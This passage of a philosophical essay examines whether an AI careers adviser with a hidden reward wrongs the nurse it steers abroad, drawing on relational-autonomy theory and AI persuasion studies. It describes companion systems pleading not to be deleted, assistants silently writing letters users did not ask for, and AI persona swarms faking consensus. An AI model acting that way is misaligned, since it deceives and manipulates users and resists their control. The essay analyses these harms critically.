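The argument about ingratiation may matter more in Ruth's case. Pettit's 1997 book treats fixing someone's agenda as a form of interference, and the adviser fixed much of Ruth's. The company could also have changed the adviser's reward at any time to favour a different country or employer. If nobody could stop it from doing so, the company, like the kind master, had power over Ruth even in months when the reward happened to favour accurate advice.

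### Readiness to answer critics

Andrea Westlund offers a relational condition that requires much less of a person's circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an autonomous person is disposed to answer to outside critics for the commitments that guide her. Westlund compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. One is ready to listen and respond to criticism, even though it does not convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. The Deferential Wife would almost certainly fail this condition, because any answer she gave critics would repeat her husband's reasons.

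Benson's student, who accepts the fashion industry's standards, might well pass this test too. Ruth raises a similar difficulty, because she can defend going abroad to anyone who asks, and the adviser may have helped her to practise. Whenever her mother raised an objection, Ruth could have taken it to the adviser that evening and got a good reply. Westlund's condition is relational because it refers to other people's perspectives, but a person can have the disposition it requires when no critic is present. An influencer can therefore cultivate that disposition in conversation, just as it can cultivate a sense of self-worth.

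Catriona Mackenzie's account helps to sort these conditions. In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), she argues that philosophers talk at cross purposes because they treat autonomy as one thing when it has three dimensions:

- Self-determination depends on the freedoms and opportunities that a person's surroundings give her.
- Self-governance depends on her skills, and on whether her choices fit her identity and values.
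- Self-authorisation depends on whether she regards herself as entitled to run her own life, an attitude that needs other people's recognition.

Mackenzie sympathises with Oshana but thinks counterexamples to Oshana's view are easy to find, because it makes favourable circumstances necessary for governing oneself at all. Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions, which lets us say that a political prisoner lacks self-determination but governs himself admirably. She also allows that a person may be highly autonomous at work while someone dominates her at home.

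Ruth's adviser could improve her skills and confidence by talking to her, but not her opportunities, which depend on employment law, her savings and who else is hiring. Good opportunities do not make up for a defect in another dimension of autonomy, so even if Ruth had full self-determination, her values might not be her own.

### Whether Ruth could leave, check or contest

Ruth's contract did not stop her from leaving the adviser, but leaving could still make her worse off. Suppose that by December the adviser held her notes, her half-finished applications and her only contacts with recruiters, and that replacing them would set her back 4 points on some scale of value. The adviser's service could then be up to 4 points worse than a rival's before she would gain by switching. This margin roughly measures the adviser's power over her, and we can estimate it without asking whether she is content.

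Attachment can also make an artificial relationship harder to give up. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe how such a relationship may displace human ties until it becomes a person's main outlet. They suggest that it can gradually make human company seem like hard work, and that constant validation can teach someone to hear disagreement as a lack of care. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. They also cite research in which companion systems gave isolated people real support, so losing one could leave such a person worse off.

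Ruth can contest the adviser by telling it that she has changed her mind, but it may still act on its earlier picture of her. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied conflicts between an assistant's picture of a user, built up over earlier conversations, and what the user now asks for. Yang collected 118 public reports, including some about companion systems that begged users not to delete them and role-playing systems that wrote a user's character as staying after the user had decided to leave. Because Yang selected these reports, they show that such behavior occurs but not how often. In tests of six language models, the models generally held on to positions from the earlier conversation, but only some acted on them by resisting the request or altering the work.

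Yang then ran an experiment with 360 participants. When the assistant openly resisted an instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched what they had asked for. When the assistant wrote a different letter without telling them, asking for a suspension instead of a cancellation, 75 per cent of people sent it. Eleven of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Others may have decided that suspension was better, so the 75 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people the assistant thwarted. But open resistance at least let people know that they had a disagreement to settle. If Ruth asked her adviser to withdraw her application and it wrote to postpone her starting date instead, she might not notice anything to contest.

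Ruth could have avoided this by writing the letter herself, and nothing we know about her suggests that she was trapped. She had a job, a family she spoke to and former colleagues who knew the work. If she could have left the adviser easily, she seems to meet Oshana's conditions for most of her life. She stayed because she liked its advice. The relational conditions therefore protect people well against influencers that trap them, but do little for someone who doesn't want to leave.

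### Influence on a person's surroundings

These conditions are hard to meet by steering a person's mind alone, because they depend partly on facts outside it. But a capable influencer may be able to change those facts too. It could reach Ruth's friends, supply her with critics, or make it harder for her to leave by keeping her records in a format that no rival could read.

Suppose the post does not suit Ruth and she asks five people about it. Each has an 80 per cent chance of telling her to stay, independently of the others, so a majority will tell her to stay about 94 per cent of the time. If the adviser has won over one of the five, who now always tells her to go, the figure falls to 82 per cent. It falls to 51 per cent if the adviser has won over two, and to zero with three. The adviser has not interfered with Ruth's own judgment, and she is sensibly following the majority of the people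 she trusts.

Ruth would be even less protected if some of the people she talked to did not exist. The adviser might recommend an online forum for nurses thinking of moving abroad, where it ran half the accounts. Some of these could make weak arguments for staying, so that Ruth would have met plenty of critics and answered them all.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describe the technology for this in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. They warn that one operator could direct many AI personas with lasting identities and memories. These personas would join real communities, adapt to how people respond, and create a false impression of consensus. The article is mainly a warning and does not measure how many opinions a working swarm has changed.

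Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. They found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and detected no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. But those accounts could not hold a separate, patient conversation with every reader. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI systems can persuade people in such conversations, at least for a while. We do not yet know whether a crowd of invented people would add much to that effect.

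Checking that accounts belong to real people would expose the invented nurses on the forum, but it would not show that the real nurses had made up their minds independently.

### Losing influence without an influencer

A person's surroundings can also change in ways that nobody planned. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. Employers have to offer workers something in return for their work, and governments depend on people to pay taxes and staff their offices. If AI systems replace people in these roles, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence, even if no system tries to seize power. They also expect losses in one area to spread to others, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.

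This forecast rests on an argument about incentives and could fail at several points. People might keep political control and use it to protect themselves, or remain necessary in more kinds of work than assumed. But it shows a weakness in conditions such as Oshana's. Ruth's right to resign gives her some power over her hospital because it would have trouble replacing her. If the hospital no longer needed nurses, she would keep the right but lose most of the power, though nobody had steered her or taken anything from her.

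### The charge of smuggled ideals

Christman accepts that oppressive relations usually damage autonomy, but he thinks they do so by alienating people from their own lives. He objects to making good relations part of the definition of autonomy. As Stoljar reconstructs his argument, theories that do this, called constitutively relational theories, imply perfectionism, and perfectionism is indefensible. In politics, perfectionism is the view that the state should promote sound ideals of how to live. Christman thinks Oshana's requirement of independence builds in an ideal of equality. Someone who knowingly chose a strict, hierarchical religious life would then lack autonomy by definition, whatever she thought about it.

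Stoljar replies that the argument conflates the claim that some things are good for people whether or not they want them with the claim that the state should favour those things. A relational theory might commit us to the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. We could even treat the theory as only a conditional claim about what social arrangements we must support if we care about autonomy.

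She adds that Christman has a similar problem, because his own test excludes reflection distorted by a lack of education, so he must think that schooling for girls is valuable even where people do not want it. This is a good reply to Christman, but both theories may still rely on contested ideals. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, accepts that relational accounts are perfectionist but thinks the ideal is too thin to worry about. If such an account implies that many of us lack autonomy, Humphries blames the world rather than the theory.

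Paternalism is a more serious difficulty. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, argues that no account that makes social relations necessary for autonomy can identify the people we should protect from being overruled for their own good. Suppose a man takes control of his wife's money and decides whom she may see. On a constitutive view, he has made her less autonomous. If only autonomous people have a right not to be overruled, she has also lost that right. Khader's worry about overruling oppressed people applies here too. Humphries denies that relational accounts are paternalist, because they oppose the unequal power that paternalism requires. The ideal they describe does oppose it, but officials could still use the woman's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason to overrule her.

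Baumann advises asking first what we want a concept of autonomy for. If we want to know whose choices others may override, Holroyd's argument is a strong reason not to use relational conditions. Relational conditions, like limits on content, work better as rules for influencers. If Ruth's adviser controlled her access to recruiters, a regulator could order the company to hand over her records and contacts. That rule also relies on an ideal, but only the ideal that people should be able to leave their advisers, which someone entering a convent could accept.

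### What is costly to fake

Legal and financial conditions are the hardest to fake. An influencer can make Ruth feel that she could leave, but an auditor can read her contract, try to transfer her records and look for other employers. To pass this inspection honestly, the company would have to give her a real way out. It could still make her unwilling to leave. These conditions therefore limit what an influencer can do to people who want to leave, but they don't show that those who stay have preferences of their own.

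An influencer can make a person ready to answer critics through conversation alone. Making it appear that the person has good critics is harder, and how much harder depends on who the critics are. Inventing a forum full of strangers may soon be easy, but imitating the person's mother or a colleague of ten years is much harder, and winning over each of them separately takes time and risks discovery.

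That protection depends on having more than one independent influencer. Five friends who form their own views are a better guide than any one of them. If all five repeat a single source that is right 80 per cent of the time, their shared answer is also right 80 per cent of the time. Five different products would not help if one company trained them all towards the same reward. If Ruth's mother, her old colleague and her union all ask the same system what a nurse in her position should do, the system's owner can influence the advice they give her without knowing that any of them has met her.

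## Whether welcome and beneficial steering still wrongs the person

Suppose that Ruth really is better off abroad. The work suits her, her health has improved, and she wouldn't go back. She might still have a complaint about how the adviser, or the company behind it, treated her, just as a good marriage can begin with a lie that one partner had no right to tell. Whether she has such a complaint is a separate question from whether her wish to go had full authority, which concerns what other people owe to her preference. She might have been wronged even if everyone ought to respect her wish.

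Few philosophers think steering must harm a person to wrong her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether a paternalistic nudge helps people does not settle whether it wrongs them. In one of its examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He probably did the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to find another way of helping her. Philosophers call such an act "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is a real objection to it, which enough good can outweigh.

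### Consent before, afterwards and never

A smoker who, like Samantha, hires a hypnotist to help her quit has no complaint when he succeeds. Garnett agrees that she is not subject to a foreign will, because she knows what he intends and does not reject it.

Ruth could have made a similar arrangement. Suppose she had told the adviser in January that she had wanted to work abroad for years but always lost her nerve, and had asked it to keep pushing her. If it had then made the same remarks, most people would see little wrong with them. But if she didn't know the system was rewarded for her leaving, her agreement to be encouraged would not have covered that incentive.

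The philosopher Patricia Greenspan illustrates the limits of such permission with Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without following them. If his crew mutinied while he was tied up, they would violate his autonomy, even though he had agreed to the ropes. Similarly, if Ruth asked an adviser to push her to go abroad, her request would not entitle the adviser to push her towards whichever hospital paid the highest fee.

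In another case, a hypnotist acts uninvited. He sits beside a smoker on a train, notices her cigarettes and talks to her in a soothing voice, and she never wants to smoke again. A week later she works out what he did and is delighted. Her approval comes too late to count as permission. She can forgive him, but he still took a liberty by not asking first.

The hypnotist might reply that he had correctly predicted her approval. Surgeons sometimes rely on the same kind of prediction when they operate on unconscious patients, but they do so because they can't ask the patients, whereas the hypnotist could have asked her.

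In some cases, asking first would spoil the benefit. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, describe a soldier coming home from Iraq who wants to surprise her husband. A friend invents a story to get him to the airport, where he is overjoyed to see her. Greenspan gives the example of cheering up a friend by drawing his attention to the good things in his life, which might fail if you told him what you were doing.

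The airport trick seems harmless partly because the husband would have agreed to it by the values he already had. It also ends within hours, when he learns everything and can complain. Ruth's adviser hid its reward from her for a year and had no plan to tell her. Greenspan considers the suggestion that manipulation is justified only when the person would endorse the process as well as the end. Ruth approves of the end, since she is glad to be living abroad, but she could still resent how the adviser got her there.

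Suppose the hypnotist on the train had also suggested that the smoker would feel grateful to him. Her thanks would then be a sign of his skill. Martin and Strudler describe how strange it would be to discover this kind of influence. In their example, you love your dog, but your wife, a neuroscientist who hates dogs, secretly implants the desires needed to make you give him away wholeheartedly. When you find out, you have no other values on which to base an objection, because the new desires fit everything else you want. They think you should still feel alienated and unsure which choice is really yours.

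If the influencer produced the approval, we have to look for consent elsewhere. Garnett's condition requires us to consider the attitudes a person had before the influence began, so we would ask what the smoker thought about uninvited hypnotists before she boarded the train.

Finally, the smoker may never learn what happened and may believe she simply went off cigarettes. No one can then appeal to her later consent, because she has never had the chance to give or refuse it. The hypnotist may still have wronged her. Someone who secretly reads your diary wrongs you even if he tells nobody and you never find out. Her ignorance also means she can't tell the hypnotist to leave her alone if he later decides that she drinks too much wine. Ruth is in this position until somebody tells her about the reward.

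### Arguments that nobody wronged her

The simplest defence of the adviser is that Ruth has more of what matters to her than she would have had without it. On this view, taking her complaint seriously would mean wishing her a worse life. But a person can object to how someone treated her without wishing for a different result. If a thief steals your train ticket and the train crashes, you have good reason to be glad you missed it, and the thief still had no right to your ticket.

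A more interesting defence compares the adviser with people whose steering we accept. Greenspan describes a teacher who feigns uncritical enthusiasm for her subject and keeps quiet about problems that might put beginners off. Her students may thank her later. Greenspan thinks we give teachers and friends the authority to influence us in this way without explaining every step. Clients give therapists a similar authority. Parents don't need such permission from a small child, because he can't yet make the decisions they make for him. The objection from upbringing therefore gives weaker support to an adviser whose user is a grown woman.

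The comparison is a good one, but it makes the defence depend on what the role of adviser permits. Most people expect a careers adviser to encourage them, and perhaps to be a little too optimistic, but not to earn a commission for steering them towards a particular career. A teacher who praised her subject because the university paid her for each recruit would also have overstepped her role, even if the recruits did well.

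Sarah Buss rejects the assumption behind most of these complaints. In a paper of 2005 she argued that our duty not to manipulate or deceive each other has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Martin and Strudler set out the core of her case, as it applies to deception, in three steps:

1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
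2. Deception does not stop her from making the choice that she sees as justified.
3. So deception does not undermine her autonomy, and if it is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason.

Buss also denies that an autonomous person would have to object to manipulation. People enjoy courtship, which involves a good deal of concealment, flattery and staging. Someone who insisted on hearing only the relevant facts about a suitor would miss one of the best things in life.

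Buss's main example comes from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by pretending to love her, then abandons her once he has succeeded. She takes an active part in the courtship and regards her love as her own decision. By Buss's first premise, that decision was autonomous, even if Johannes wronged her.

Martin and Strudler reply that the first premise is too generous, because a choice can rest on so much error that it no longer expresses what the person wants. They allow two exceptions. A mistake does not make a choice any less the person's own if they knew they were gambling, as Columbus did when he sailed west believing he might reach India, or if the mistake was their own fault. Neither exception covers Cordelia, who thought that she and Johannes were both gambling for love when he was after something else.

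This reply is not straightforward to apply to Ruth, because everything she believes about the post is true. Her mistake was about the adviser. She took the twenty points it raised for a fair picture of the choice, and she had no reason to think otherwise. Martin and Strudler also say that Cordelia, by trusting Johannes, entrusted part of her decision to him. Ruth did the same when she let the adviser tell her what she needed to consider. Buss would point out that Ruth made the choice she saw as justified. But she had left part of the work of justifying it to a system that was promoting one of the answers.

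Buss's remarks about courtship are harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the manipulation an autonomous person would agree to may not be the wrongful kind. That concedes a lot to Buss, since it means much manipulation is innocent, but it doesn't help the adviser. Martin and Strudler think good seduction requires the person being seduced to have a fair idea of what is going on and play along, and Ruth was not playing along.

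### Arguments that a wrong remains

The most direct argument is that steering disrespects a person's judgment. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation is objectionable because it uses the victim's judgment rather than bypassing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a manipulator relies on the victim's own deliberation to carry out his plan. She can still respond to reasons, but he has made that ability serve his ends. Renzo says this remains true when the manipulator wants only her happiness, because he still imposes that end on her and does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

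Renzo's account fits Ruth's case well, perhaps better than any account based on damage to her reasoning. But it needs a way to exempt ordinary persuaders, since a friend who argues that Ruth should go also relies on her deliberation to get the result he wants. The difference may be the one Yaffe noticed, since a friend who wants her to decide well would not keep correcting her if the reasons favoured staying.

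Greenspan's own explanation is that a manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over someone else's choice. We give others some of this power when we talk to them, because we let their reactions affect how we see our options, usually without thinking. Greenspan compares manipulation to price-fixing. The comparison helps explain how manipulation can wrong people who are glad of the result, because a customer may love the coat she bought and still object that the shops had secretly agreed on the price. It also explains why manipulation by a subordinate with no other way of being heard seems less objectionable, since the terms were unfair to begin with.

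On this account, Ruth's complaint would not depend on how the move turned out. The company could shape what she thought about every evening, and she had no influence over the company because she didn't know there was anything to negotiate. People who value non-domination would object to that power even if it only did her good.

The steering may also have taken a choice from Ruth. This objection is strongest where the benefit is greatest. The steering improved her life only if she would have stayed home after a balanced conversation, and in that case it led her to a decision she would not have reached from a fair view of the reasons. If she would have gone abroad anyway, the steering did her no good. The company therefore can't claim credit for the improvement and also say that she would have made the same decision without the steering.

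A defender could answer that some people would gladly give up one decision for forty better years. That is quite possible, which is why prior consent matters so much. Ruth could have agreed to that trade in January, but the company made it without her consent.

Sophie Gibert thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. If so, the company most likely infringed Ruth's right to expect that an adviser is not secretly working for someone else. Lawyers and financial advisers have long had a similar duty, and clients can complain of a breach even if they made money.

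### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments that use nudges face a version of this problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, wrote that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) interprets this standard by sorting nudges into three groups.

People often already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Other people know they lack self-control. Ted has tried to give up smoking and is glad when the horrible pictures on the packet finally make him stop. Both men approve of the influence beforehand and afterwards, so the standard is easy to apply.

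A nudge can create the preference by which people judge it. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and has no wish to change. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one and kept it. Either nudge would make her better off as judged by herself, so the employer can't use that standard to choose between them.

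Ruth's adviser would do very well by this standard. So would an adviser with the opposite reward, as long as the nurses it kept at home were equally pleased with their decisions. Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no single answer here, but he thinks it still rules some things out. An employer who filled the canteen with salads nobody liked would fail it. To choose between outcomes that people would approve of, he suggests looking directly at their welfare, or seeing what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. He also admits that it isn't entirely comforting to satisfy the standard by changing people's preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

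The economist Robert Sugden thinks there is a more basic problem. In another of Sunstein's cases, a doctor gets Thomas to agree to an operation by stressing what he would lose without it, but could have got him to refuse by stressing what he would lose by having it. Sunstein assumes Thomas will be content either way. Sugden imagines him looking at a medical website shortly before the operation and finding the risks presented the opposite way. He may now wish he had refused. Thomas's judgment about what makes him better off depends on the context he is in, so we can't use it to decide which context the doctor should put him in.

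One response would be to look for the preference Thomas would have if he were fully informed and free from bias. Sugden doubts that any such underlying preference exists. He and his colleagues argue that psychology does not support the picture of a rational agent with stable preferences trapped inside an error-prone shell.

Sugden also doubts that many people want to be steered. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem of self-control, large or small, 70 per cent said they did. Sugden replies that the question set a very low threshold and began by stating that many others believed they had such a problem, which is itself a nudge. He would look at how many people use devices that restrict their own choices. One British betting firm let its 2.7 million online users lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly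 one in 900. That is a lower limit on how many would welcome help, since many of the firm's customers may have no problem. But it suggests that an influencer should not assume people would have asked for its influence if they had thought of it.

Sugden's point about Thomas applies less well to Ruth once she has lived abroad for two years, because her values have changed in a lasting way and no website is likely to undo her love of adventure. Pettigrew is interested in such cases. He takes up a worry that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raised in 2019, that someone may approve of a nudge only because it led to an experience that transformed what she values. He proposes a different test based on her aggregate utility, which combines the values she holds at different times in her life.

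With the figures we used for scoring by the later self, every self scores staying at 8, because Ruth's values don't change if she stays. If she goes, her earlier self scores the outcome at 3 and her later self scores it at 9. Going therefore has the higher weighted score only if the later self has more than five-sixths of the weight.

This improves on asking only the later Ruth, because it also counts her earlier values, but the result depends heavily on the weights. If every year of her life counted equally, and she held her old values for one year and her new ones for forty, going would score about 8.9 and the steering would pass easily. An influencer that changed people early would nearly always pass. Like the earlier formulas, the test can't distinguish a planted wish from one that Ruth discovered on her own. It may be a sensible way to judge which of two lives is better for her, but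 it can't show whether the company was entitled to choose between them.

### Being glad later

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that a common defence of a doubtful act, that everyone was glad of it in the end, can be a bad one even when the gladness is reasonable. She discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which a girl of fourteen wants to have a child. If the girl does, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, even though waiting would have been better. Her later gladness is reasonable because it responds to someone she now loves, but that person gave her no reason to become pregnant at fourteen, when he did not exist.

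Harman returned to the problem in 2015, when she considered whether parents are reliable guides to what having children is like. One objection to relying on them is that they may treat being glad their children exist as evidence about whether they made a good choice.

Ruth's gladness may be of the same kind. Suppose she has married a man she met at the new hospital. She can't wish she had stayed at home without wishing she had never met him, and nobody would expect her to wish that. But if she had stayed, she might have married somebody else and been just as unwilling to give him up. The adviser could count on her forming attachments wherever it sent her. Her gladness shows that the move did not turn out badly, but it is very little evidence that she was right to go or that the adviser was right to send her.

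### Dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

Many people approve of at least one real, unrequested attempt to change people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory in their own words, gave their evidence for it and rated how strongly they believed it. Some then had a three-round conversation with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers instructed to argue against the theory. The others talked to it about something unrelated.

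The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up doubting the theory more than they believed it. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false. When a participant named a conspiracy that had really happened, the model did not reduce belief in it.

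In a follow-up by the same three researchers, the conversations lost most of their effect when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues repeated the treatment in 2025 with 955 people and told some of them they were talking to a human expert. Beliefs weakened by about the same amount whoever people thought they were talking to. It therefore seems that people changed their minds because of what the model told them, not because they were in awe of a machine.

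The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but they had not asked anyone to talk them out of their beliefs, and some might have rejected the attempt. Defenders of the experiment can point out that the model answered the reasons each person had given, that people could argue back or close the window, and that the conversation took only a few minutes. Several of the objections to Ruth's adviser therefore do not apply here. Nobody came to depend on the model to tell them what to think about, and it did not have a year to prepare them to approve of it.

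Its accuracy matters too, but accuracy alone would not be enough. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, published by Costello and others in January 2026, reversed the goal. In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. It was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and people rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy, so their approval did not show which model had treated them well. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to raise belief.

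That last result suggests why a rule of accuracy protects people who are discussing a conspiracy theory. The evidence as a whole counts against most such theories, so a model that has to keep to the truth soon runs out of things to say for them. The same rule would do little for Ruth, because her adviser already kept to the truth and, with twenty good points on each side, could have argued either way at length.
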